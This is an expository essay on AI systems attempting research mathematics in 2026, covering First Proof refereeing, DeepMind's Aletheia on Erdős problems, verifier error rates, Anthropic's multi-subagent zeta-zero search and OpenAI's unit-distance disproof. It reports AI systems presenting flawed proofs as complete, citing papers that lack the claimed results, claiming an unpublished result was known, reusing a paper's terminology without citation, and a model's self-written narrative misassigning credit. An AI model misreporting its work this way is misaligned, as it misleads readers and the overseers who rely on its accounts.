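*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the much stricter conditions of First Proof's next two rounds. Outside mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any of the ten. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, once each, for up to 24 hours and without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times, divide up the work and check the results.

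Thirty referees met at Harvard in early June 2026 to read 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. Each proof had at least two referees and passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If a proof had a mathematical error, the referees asked themselves whether they would trust another expert's correction without seeing it.

The October round used ten more problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages, and again 30 referees. First Proof (2026) says it introduced negative scores so that giving no answer would score better than giving a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each system used.

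| Round | System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro, with help from Gemini and Claude | 6 |
| June | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with help from Gemini and Claude | 9 |
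| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

In June, a fault in OpenAI's servers probably kept ProofCouncil from a seventh success, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem. Technical faults also disrupted Momus's run. In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege declined to answer five of them, and three of its five proofs were correct. Humanize, the only entry built on a model anyone can download, made major errors in every proof it submitted.

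In June the referees passed 17 of the 39 proofs, or 44%. Some of the others were openly presented as partial, but several of the rest would have misled a reader outside the field. The systems tended to work out the routine parts in great detail and rush the hardest step, often citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed that theorem to the problem's own author. For problem 5, it presented its proof as complete but relied on a property that holds almost everywhere when the argument needed it everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have had trouble spotting.

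ProofCouncil solved problem 5, which concerns the long-run behaviour of a randomly driven equation. The referees found its proof novel, and one intermediate result was stronger than the corresponding step in the human solution, which had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. The solutions to problem 2 were less original. Richard Schwartz had rephrased a theorem about paper Möbius bands so that a solver would have to either find a new proof or recognise that his published proof was relevant and translate it. The three successful systems translated it, and ProofCouncil kept Schwartz's labels and terminology without citing the paper.

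ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117, or $23 for each correct one, while ProofCouncil's cost $3,186, or $531 for each correct one. By October the cost per correct answer had fallen to about $5 for GPT-6 Astra alone and $210 for ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil gave two more correct answers than Astra alone that month and cost $1,852 more. Most of the cost of a harness therefore goes to a few harder problems and to problems it fails to solve. In June, for example, $951 of ProofCouncil's cost went to problem 4, which it did not fully prove.

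### 700 Erdős problems

Unlike the organisers of First Proof, Google DeepMind had no known answers to check against when it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems that an online database still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which took one week in December 2025. The team could not have read hundreds of candidate proofs carefully, so Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary prose, made the first selection. A broader group of mathematicians, most of whom did not specialise in the problem they were checking, then cut the candidates to 27 for the team's experts.

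| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions that passed the verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The final success rate of 1.9% is consistent with Tao's estimate from January 2026. Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question Erdős did not mean to ask. A few of the published statements, some of them in Erdős's own papers, contained errors that made the problems too easy. More often, a term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the database's conventions.

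Of the 13 that remained, nine already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution to five of them. For the other four it wrote its own proof, and people later discovered an earlier one. One of these problems closely resembles a question from a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. Feng and colleagues found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning that it had copied these proofs, but they could not exclude what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model repeats something from its training data without identifying the source.

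The four new results include two complete solutions and two answers to one part of a problem. None would make a research paper on its own, and some are at the level of a student exercise. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because few people had paid attention to them. Human verifiers disagreed about the original proof for the best of the four, a solution to problem 1051. Four mathematicians accepted it, while a fifth objected that it skipped an important step by calling it a consequence of "standard comparison theorems". They argued without reaching agreement, so the published version uses the output of another run.

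### How many accepted proofs are right

The low yield among Aletheia's accepted solutions is what one should expect from a verifier that makes even a moderate number of mistakes. Let p be the share of a system's solutions that are right, and f the share of wrong ones that pass the verifier. Suppose that every right solution passes. Out of N solutions, pN are right and pass, and f(1 − p)N are wrong and pass. The share of accepted solutions that are right is therefore

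p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If 5% of proofs are right and the verifier accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are right is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. About two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong because so many were wrong to begin with. If a proof must instead pass three independent checks of this kind, only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of wrong proofs are accepted, and the share of accepted proofs that are right rises to 98%.

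A longer search does not improve the ratio. Suppose a system keeps writing proofs until one passes. Each attempt has probability p of producing a right proof that is accepted and probability f(1 − p) of producing a wrong one that is accepted. Otherwise, the system tries again. The first accepted proof therefore has a 34% chance of being right, whether it arrives after ten attempts or ten thousand. On a problem where only one proof in a thousand is right, that chance falls to 1%. An imperfect verifier is thus least useful on the hardest problems, which need the most attempts.

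*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) raised this problem early. Coverage curves like those of Brown and colleagues had encouraged people to hope that they could keep generating solutions until a correct one appeared. Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that in many settings the only verifiers are software tests or language models, which let some wrong solutions through.

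Aletheia's figures allow a rough estimate of f. The verifier rejected solutions to 488 of the 700 problems, and people found 137 of the accepted solutions fundamentally flawed. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong solutions, so f was 22%. If some of the 488 were right, or if Aletheia offered no solution for some problems, f was higher. With p at about 9%, the formula gives 31.5%, which matches the 63 correct solutions out of 200.

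A verifier can also reject correct solutions. If it accepts only a share s of them, the formula becomes sp/(sp + f(1 − p)). With the rates of Nvidia's strict Olympiad judges (s = 19% and f = 1%), half of the accepted proofs would be wrong when p is 5%. If the judges accepted every correct proof, only 16% would be wrong. A system can rely on strict judges only when its search produces correct proofs fairly often.

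### Why similar models make the same mistakes

The 98% figure assumes that the three checks are independent, meaning that when one check passes a wrong proof, the others are no more likely to pass it. Suppose instead that 5% of wrong proofs contain a flaw the model cannot detect, and so always pass. If each check independently passes 5.3% of the other wrong proofs, a single check still passes 10% of all wrong proofs. Three checks reject nearly all the wrong proofs with detectable flaws, but the 5% with undetectable flaws remain. Only 51% of accepted proofs are then right, and further checks would leave that figure at 51%.

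A model can miss errors in its own proof because the check draws on the same training as the proof. If the model wrongly attributes a theorem to a paper, it may cite the theorem when writing the proof and accept the citation when checking it. Repeating the check changes the random choice of words but not what the model learned in training. Using another company's model should help, though probably not completely, since the companies train on much of the same public text.

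In the June round of First Proof, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used the same base model and solved exactly the same five problems. They also failed in the same way on problem 3, which concerns the probability that a weighted average of biased coin flips reaches its expected value. Both proofs relied on a comparison theorem and an estimate for binomial tails that do not appear to be in the sources cited for them. The referees constructed a counterexample to the harness's comparison theorem. The problem's authors had suspected that the full answer was about as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years, so a complete proof should have aroused suspicion. The harness's attempt cost $637, and the single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $16.

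For problem 3, ProofCouncil, which could also call Gemini and Claude, produced a proof of special cases only, and the referees accepted it. This fits the idea that a mixture of models catches more errors, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways, so we can't settle the question from one problem.

Developers have responded by adding checks, like the 64 in DeepSeekMath-V2, and by using different checkers. In one set of experiments, Moshkov and colleagues also had a single model check each proof 64 times, and accepted the proof only if at least 60 verdicts remained and all were favourable. But they counted a problem as solved only when a jury of other companies' models gave the chosen proof full marks.

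### The hours that checking takes

In First Proof, human referees made the final decision on each proof. If each of the 30 referees in June worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 39 proofs, or about 12 hours per proof and 28 hours per proof that passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took an average of 39 minutes to write each of the nine answers with a recorded time, at a cost of about $12 each. In October another 30 referees met for two days, and the systems produced 23 correct proofs in total, or about 21 hours of refereeing per correct proof under the same assumption.

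These estimates leave out recruiting referees and writing up decisions. Two days is also very quick for refereeing a proof, which typically takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, though most of that time is presumably waiting. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the magazine that grading AI proofs is "painful, thankless" work. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the June round.

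Proofs that are nearly right can take the longest to check or fix. On problem 8, ProofCouncil said a result was known, but it is not in the literature. The referees thought the result was probably true, spent a lot of time considering how to prove it, and debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions. A referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix all the issues in ProofCouncil's proof on problem 10.

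Lean can replace line-by-line reading of proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, gave five models up to $300 per problem, and accepted only solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other models solved none. Astra's attempts cost at most $10,200 per solution, and nobody had to read the wrong proofs.

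Still, Lean would have saved Feng and colleagues only part of their work. Their longest step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had in mind. At one point they had nine solutions that appeared new. Searches and outside experts reduced the number to four, and all five withdrawals were due to earlier publications, not mathematical errors.

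## What recorded attempts show about how models search

There are too many possible texts for a model to find its proofs by typing at random, but it could still be trying standard techniques until one works. We can't check this from finished proofs, which leave out the failed attempts, but a few groups have published records of whole searches.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analyzes eleven attempts by one language model at a problem he wrote. The problem is from Tier 4, the hardest set in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems. Its answer is a large whole number, a sum over a family of algebraic objects. The model started from scratch each time, could run code, and used roughly 100,000 reasoning tokens or more per attempt. One of the eleven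 attempts produced the correct answer.

Naskręcki's solution has seven steps, which he describes only in outline to avoid giving the method away. The table shows how many attempts completed, partly found or missed each step.

| Step | Completed | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure inside the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number attached to the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
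| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive auxiliary objects from them | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count through the auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

In all eleven attempts, the model began by identifying an algebraic structure, running brute-force experiments on small cases, and working out how two natural ways of counting the solutions are related. This took the first 20–30% of the tokens, and the attempts diverged only afterwards. A mathematician might well start this way, and a blind procedure would not produce the same sensible opening eleven times.

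Pooling the attempts would have helped less than a reader might expect from the table. Together, the ten failed attempts completed only steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. Someone combining their best parts would have had to work out which parts were right and then complete the other three steps. A vote on the answer would also have failed, because two attempts answered zero and only one gave the correct number.

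Three more attempts extrapolated from small cases, and their guesses were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. The guesses were close to each other because the attempts shared an error, probably a wrong estimate of how many cases meet the constraints, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Averaging them would not remove the error, even with more guesses of the same kind.

A reader also could not have picked out the right answer by how confident the model sounded. The model called its result "our best guess" in the successful attempt and expressed much the same doubt in the failed ones. One reason was that it could not run its program for the value in the question before the session ended. Naskręcki could identify the success only because he already knew the answer.

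An attempt that completes one step also seems more likely to complete others. If the steps were independent, the completion rates in the table imply that about one attempt in 93,000 would complete all seven. One of the eleven attempts did. These rates are very rough, and for three of the steps the successful attempt is the only one that counts as complete. Still, the likely explanation is that fully recognising the special class in step 3 makes the later steps much easier, as an insight should. A larger sample might change this conclusion, because one success in eleven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

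Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude models write programs and run commands, and its numbers don't always agree. Each attempt is scored out of seven, with one point for a completed step and half a point for a partial one. The analysis gives the ten failures an average of 2.2, but applying that rule to the step table gives 2.9. The analysis also concludes that searching deeply works better than searching broadly, although the weakest attempts used fewer strategies than the strongest. The final answers and the three percentages are therefore better evidence than the judgements about whether a step was partly found.

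Five failed attempts that submitted a program averaged 3.4 points, while four that put no effort into developing an algorithm averaged 0.6. One conclusion is that writing code forces a model to reason more rigorously. But understanding may instead come first, since a model that has not understood the problem's structure has nothing to program and can only guess.

### Sixty subagents and the Riemann hypothesis

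No information could pass between Naskręcki's eleven attempts. In August 2026 Anthropic released the record of a much larger search, in which later attempts had access to accounts of earlier ones.

The search concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still open at the time of this search, is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, the critical line. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that the share of these zeros on the line is greater than zero. Norman Levinson raised the proven share to one third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it above two fifths in 1989. The record since 2020 was five twelfths, or about 41.6%. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

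Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. In a first session it tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second, one instance of the model launched and coordinated about 60 subagents, separate instances that each saw only a written brief and the files it named. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens, about a seventh of the 218 million that Nvidia's system used on problem 1 of the 2026 Olympiad.

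The number of failures alone suggests trial and error. In Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, Claude sorts the 60 subagent launches by what each turned out to do. Thirty were failed or unused attempts on the hypothesis, including two that Sumner interrupted before they ran. Two supplied the core ideas, thirteen checked other subagents' claims, six produced additional material for the paper, and seven led to unrelated results or tools. One wrote the paper and one searched the literature.

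The first session left a list of 106 ideas that had survived their own tests. The coordinator judged that every one was a known theorem in new words, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a finite numerical check, or close to a tautology. It then used the list to tell subagents what not to repeat.

Nearly every research brief also required a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that works equally well for such a function cannot prove the hypothesis. A search that uses these tests is not brute force, because one test can use the structure of the problem to eliminate a whole family of arguments.

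The successful line of work began with a failed attempt by a subagent called R4 to construct a mathematical space on which a certain quantity would always be positive, as the hypothesis requires. R4 found that the quantity was often negative. The coordinator did nothing with this result for twelve hours. Then Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator suggested that the negative part might be useful for counting the zeros that lie off the line. It sent a new subagent, E2, to find an upper limit for that count using only the primes.

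E2 worked for three and a half hours without internet access. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), it concluded after fifty minutes that the plan would yield nothing, because the negative count, when correctly defined, was zero in every range it could compute. Ninety minutes later, it wrote down a complete argument that reversed the plan by counting the positive part instead.

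The coverage formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not describe a search like this, in which E2's brief depended on R4's failure and E2's argument depended on the failure of its own brief. Researchers who build on each other's failed attempts work in much the same way. Luck also played a part, because the coordinator launched E2 for a reason that turned out to be wrong.

### How the argument reached two thirds

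The argument begins with a formula of André Weil's, which gives certain sums over the zeros in terms of the primes, so one can compute the sums without knowing where the zeros are. Claude arranged such sums in a large symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, which may be positive or negative. Each distinct zero on the critical line can contribute at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair can also contribute at most one.

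Let N be the number of zeros in a tall section of the plane, s the number of distinct zeros on the line, and p the number of pairs of zeros off the line. Then s + 2p is at most N, and the number of positive eigenvalues is at most s + p.

The primes supply two more facts. With suitable scaling, and ignoring small errors, the eigenvalues add up to N and their squares add up to 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least N²/(4N/3) = 3N/4 of them must then be positive. So s + p is at least 3N/4. Doubling this and subtracting s + 2p, which is at most N, gives

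s ≥ 3N/2 − N = N/2.

At least half of the zeros therefore lie on the line, a proportion already well above the record. The coordinator responded, "my prior is that it's wrong". It sent the argument to three subagents that could not read one another's reports, and asked each to check one place where the proof might fail. None could refute it, but one found a gap in the write-up and proposed a fix.

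Sumner then wrote "Push it to ⅔", a target that the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. Two thirds was a natural goal because Hugh Montgomery had reached it in 1973 for a related question, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery's proof uses the fact that every zero has a whole-number multiplicity m. Since (m − 1)² cannot be negative, m² ≥ 2m − 1.

The coordinator put Montgomery's argument in the brief for another subagent, but predicted that the way forward lay in sums of higher powers. The subagent tested the brief's assumptions numerically and found some of them false. It then proved a version of Montgomery's inequality for matrices, in five lines. Applied to Claude's matrix, this gives

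s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

The first term is four times the sum of the eigenvalues, the second is the maximum total correction for zeros on and off the line, and the third is the sum of the squares. A better choice of the functions behind the matrix lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the share from 66.7% to 67.2%.

An infrastructure fault stopped the subagent four minutes after it had saved the inequality, before it had written anything about the zeros. The coordinator looked through the files, recognised how the inequality could be used, checked the five lines and restarted the subagent, which then finished.

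The subagent also missed a consequence of its own result. It reported that its method could show only that one third of the zeros are both on the line and simple (of multiplicity one). Other instances later found that the same inequality gives two thirds for zeros with both properties as well.

### How much of the argument was new

Most of the ingredients in *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) came from other people. The paper credits Enrico Bombieri with observing in 2000 that the negative eigenvalues count pairs of zeros off the critical line. The sum of squares is Montgomery's. Farzad Aryan in 2022, and Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh in 2024, showed that Montgomery's calculation with primes does not need the Riemann hypothesis.

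Experts had also come close to the result itself. In September 2025, Goldston (2025) described a conditional version, in which at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line if all of them lie in a thin strip around it. Goldston and Suriajaya (2025), in *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, then showed that removing the hypothesis from Montgomery's proof would prove that two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the line. The obstacle was that zeros off the line can make individual terms negative, so one can no longer discard terms safely. Claude's contribution was to count eigenvalues instead of requiring each term to be positive.

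The model does not seem to have copied this step from a source in its context. Nothing that E2 read before starting work mentions Montgomery, pair correlation (the name for Montgomery's method) or the counting of positive eigenvalues. E2 recalled the 2024 theorem from training, and was not sure it had the details right. The subagent that searched the literature learned only later that Goldston and Suriajaya had posed the problem in print. But the coordinator had given E2 the goal, by asking in its brief whether the method could prove that a fixed share of the zeros lies on the line.

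In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said that the question had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one. He saw no way to extend it to the hypothesis itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took it as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it. Anthropic's own, more restrained account describes the main step as simply writing down an inequality, and attributes the success partly to the courage to treat the positive and negative parts together. These views are compatible because the new idea is real but small, and it completed a programme that other people had nearly finished.

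Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the proof, and Claude produced a Lean version with another employee. Conrey and Goldston also read the paper. Anthropic says that Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. They did contain little mathematics, but the request for new ideas led directly to E2, and the demand for two thirds led to the final result.

### Puzzles with a short way and a long way

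The zeta search is a single case, and nobody knows what a brute-force proof of the same theorem would look like. Puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because many can be solved either with a trick or by a laborious method. The controlled studies below tested models from 2025, which are much weaker than current ones.

*Creativity or Brute Force* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, the strongest of them OpenAI's o3, on puzzles from the website Braingle. The team took the 250 mathematical and 250 logical puzzles that users rated hardest, then removed those with unclear wording, leaving 242 and 236. They used two prompts, each with and without a hint. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked for rigorous mathematics and discouraged guesswork and brute force.

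The researchers then had o3 classify the solutions as brute-force or creative. A brute-force solution searches the possibilities exhaustively. Typical signs are code, guessing and checking, or more computation than a person could manage. A creative solution reframes the puzzle or finds a shortcut.

Every model avoided brute force on a sizeable share of the puzzles, but also used it on some that people had solved without it. The stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, used it much less than the smallest model did. The prompt for rigorous mathematics and the hints each reduced its use, and combining them reduced it most. Brute force was also more common on puzzles whose human solution the model could not summarise accurately, which suggests that models, much like people, try possibilities one by one when they don't find the trick.

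Han and colleagues also had o3 divide solutions into steps and label each step as creative or routine. The human solutions to the mathematical puzzles averaged 6.4 steps, 2.0 of them creative. For the 30 hardest of these puzzles, o3's own solutions averaged 7.7 steps, also 2.0 of them creative. The comparison is loose, because the human average covers the whole set and o3 labeled its own work. The results are consistent with o3 using about as many creative steps per puzzle as a person and somewhat more routine ones.

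o3 missed a shortcut in one puzzle, which asks for a six-digit number. The longest clue concerns the sum of the number and its five rotations, made by repeatedly moving the first digit to the end. Every digit appears once in each position, so this sum is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution uses this clue first, which leaves few candidates. o3 used it last, writing out the rotations of a candidate and adding them up. Han and colleagues suspect that it ranked the clues by length instead of by how much they reveal.

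Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a related tendency in Grok 4, a model from xAI, which paid for the evaluation. One contest problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the original and rotated curves meet in a particular quadrant. Grok 4 and the other leading models computed the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting quartic. A person may notice that, because the parabola is symmetric, rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The required point lies on that line, so it can be found with a quadratic equation.

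Grok 4 was the first model in MathArena's tests to solve another problem, about a random line through a regular hexagon. It placed the hexagon in coordinates and evaluated a fourfold integral. The official solution works up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, and gives a better sense of why the answer is what it is.

The definition in Han and colleagues' study counts very long computation as a sign of brute force. This is too broad for the coordinate solutions, because they aren't blind search.

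Translating a figure into equations uses the structure that all such figures share, but not whatever is special about the particular figure. By contrast, one contest question is a true brute-force problem. It asks how many triples of positive integers up to 729 have cubes whose sum is a multiple of 2,187. A short program can test all 387 million triples, while Grok 4, working without code, got the answer right twice in 100 attempts.

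Naskręcki, one of two mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch AI, found that on very difficult problems the model started searches in many directions without any clear strategy. This is closer to what the critics have in mind. The tendency to calculate also continued after the models of 2025. SU-01, the small model that reached 35 points with Huang and Yang's loop, solved its geometry problems with coordinates too. But a stronger model can also find a conceptual route, as the zeta argument shows.

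A study published in *PNAS* in November 2025 compared effort rather than method. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. The individual problems and the types of problem that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both, and the most demanding was a set of puzzles that required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

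Fedorenko finds the agreement striking because nobody designed the models to think like people. But the agreement is weak evidence against brute force, because an exhaustive search also takes longer on harder problems. Two solvers can therefore take longer on the same problems and still use quite different methods.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text that a model wrote, and the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. This affects any conclusion about how the model found a proof, but not the proof's validity, which a reader or Lean can check without knowing where the proof came from.

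De Varda told MIT News that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsensical passages even when the final answer is correct. He infers that the model probably does the actual computation internally, in an abstract form, rather than in the words. The model may instead have corrected an error without writing the correction down, or the faulty passage may not have mattered. But if an answer can be correct despite a wrong step, the written steps are not a complete account of how the model reached it.

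In a problem from the 2024 Olympiad, a snail has to cross a grid that contains hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The answer is three. Grok 4 never solved the problem in Epoch AI's ten trials, but several times it answered three with a strategy that fails when two monsters are diagonally adjacent. The number must have come from somewhere other than the stated argument, perhaps a lucky guess or a memory of the published answer.

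The record of the zeta search has a similar limitation. Anthropic's transcripts leave out the model's private reasoning and show only how long each silence lasted. E2 was silent for 32 minutes before writing its first theorem, and almost silent for about 37 minutes before writing the argument for one half. It probably worked out the ideas during these silences.

Claude also wrote the narrative of the search from the logs, and no person edited it. The logs contradict two of the coordinator's earlier statements. The coordinator had credited one referee with a repair that another had proposed, and a third with a simplification that the two-thirds subagent had written about 15 minutes before that referee first read it. These errors are small, but they show that a model's summary of its own work can be wrong even when the full record is available.

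Files and commands are better evidence, because they are timestamped and do not depend on the model's description of itself. At 22:12 E2 saved an outline of its report that did not include an argument about positive eigenvalues. At 22:31 it wrote a script with an extra, unexplained column that used only the primes to compute what fraction of the eigenvalues had to be positive. It wrote the full argument at 23:48, so whatever happened during the silences, E2 was calculating the decisive quantity more than an hour before it wrote down its purpose.

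## OpenAI's open-problem results, from one disproof in May 2026 to 372 problems in October

Anthropic's logs record one search in detail, but a single success doesn't show how often such searches fail. In 2026 OpenAI published less about how its searches ran but more about what they cost. In May it announced one disproof. In August it released ten results with a cost but no count of failures. In October it released hundreds of results and also gave the approximate number of problems its model had tried.

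### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points anywhere on a flat sheet. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of his proposed upper limit, and raised the prize to $500 around 1995.

A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance, one that occurs in many directions, becomes one unit. On a grid of whole-number points, for example, a step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up. Counting reflections, 16 steps have this length. If we rescale the grid so that √65 becomes one unit, most points have 16 partners one unit away, and the grid has about 8n pairs.

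The number 65 works well because its prime factors, 5 and 13, each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. In the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, every such prime splits into two factors, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, so 65 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. Larger grids allow more primes, and Erdős obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could stop it from doing so.

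On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries can create many more differences of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers (endless sequences of number systems, each built from the one before) and the theory of Golod and Shafarevich, which shows that such sequences exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

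The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny, and the best known upper limit, proved in 1984, still allows an exponent of 4/3. A rough comparison of the two formulas suggests that a gain of 0.014 overtakes Erdős's grid only when the number of points has about 10²¹ digits. Trying out arrangements of points on a computer would therefore never have revealed the improvement, so the model must have searched through ideas about number systems.

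### Known tools and a wrong conjecture

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search through proof strategies. It had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, including this one.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and commented on it in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to this standard. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the paper showed models having "original ingenious ideas" and carrying them through. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto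 called the proof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

An article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) is more sceptical about the method. It argues that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. The article adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

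The first of these contributions matters because most mathematicians in combinatorial geometry expected the conjecture to be true, although Noga Alon of Princeton believes they had all thought about the problem. A solver who thinks a counterexample unlikely will look for one late or not at all, and by Solomonoff's rule this makes the search longer however short the counterexample is. Such expectations also affect models. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who used GPT-5.2 on the Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they presented the problem as easier.

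The phrase "known approaches" understates the second contribution. Mathematicians knew the tools but did not know that they applied to this problem. Choosing class field towers from all of mathematics for a question about points in a plane is the kind of step that removes most of a search.

### Papers that built on the disproof

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, judges AI proofs by whether they teach people something new about the problem. He gave this one "a moderated yes", because it showed that constructions from number theory are much more relevant to such geometric questions than people had suspected. He soon helped confirm this.

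Bloom, Sawin and two other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture. The conjecture is about how many different sums and products a set of numbers gives when its members are added and multiplied in pairs. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 sums and 42 products, while the first ten powers of two give 55 sums and 19 products. The conjecture is, roughly, that for large sets at least one of the two counts grows almost as fast as the square of the set's size. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

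By August, OpenAI had listed four more papers that followed from the disproof. Two are in mathematics, on repeated distances in another kind of grid and on a question about polynomials. The other two are in computer science. One is about how long it takes to find the two points farthest apart in a high-dimensional set, and the other is about how much information two parties must exchange to decide whether a point lies on a line.

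The companion paper probably helped, since people had written up the background and a shorter version of the proof for that one result.

### Ten results for about $2,000

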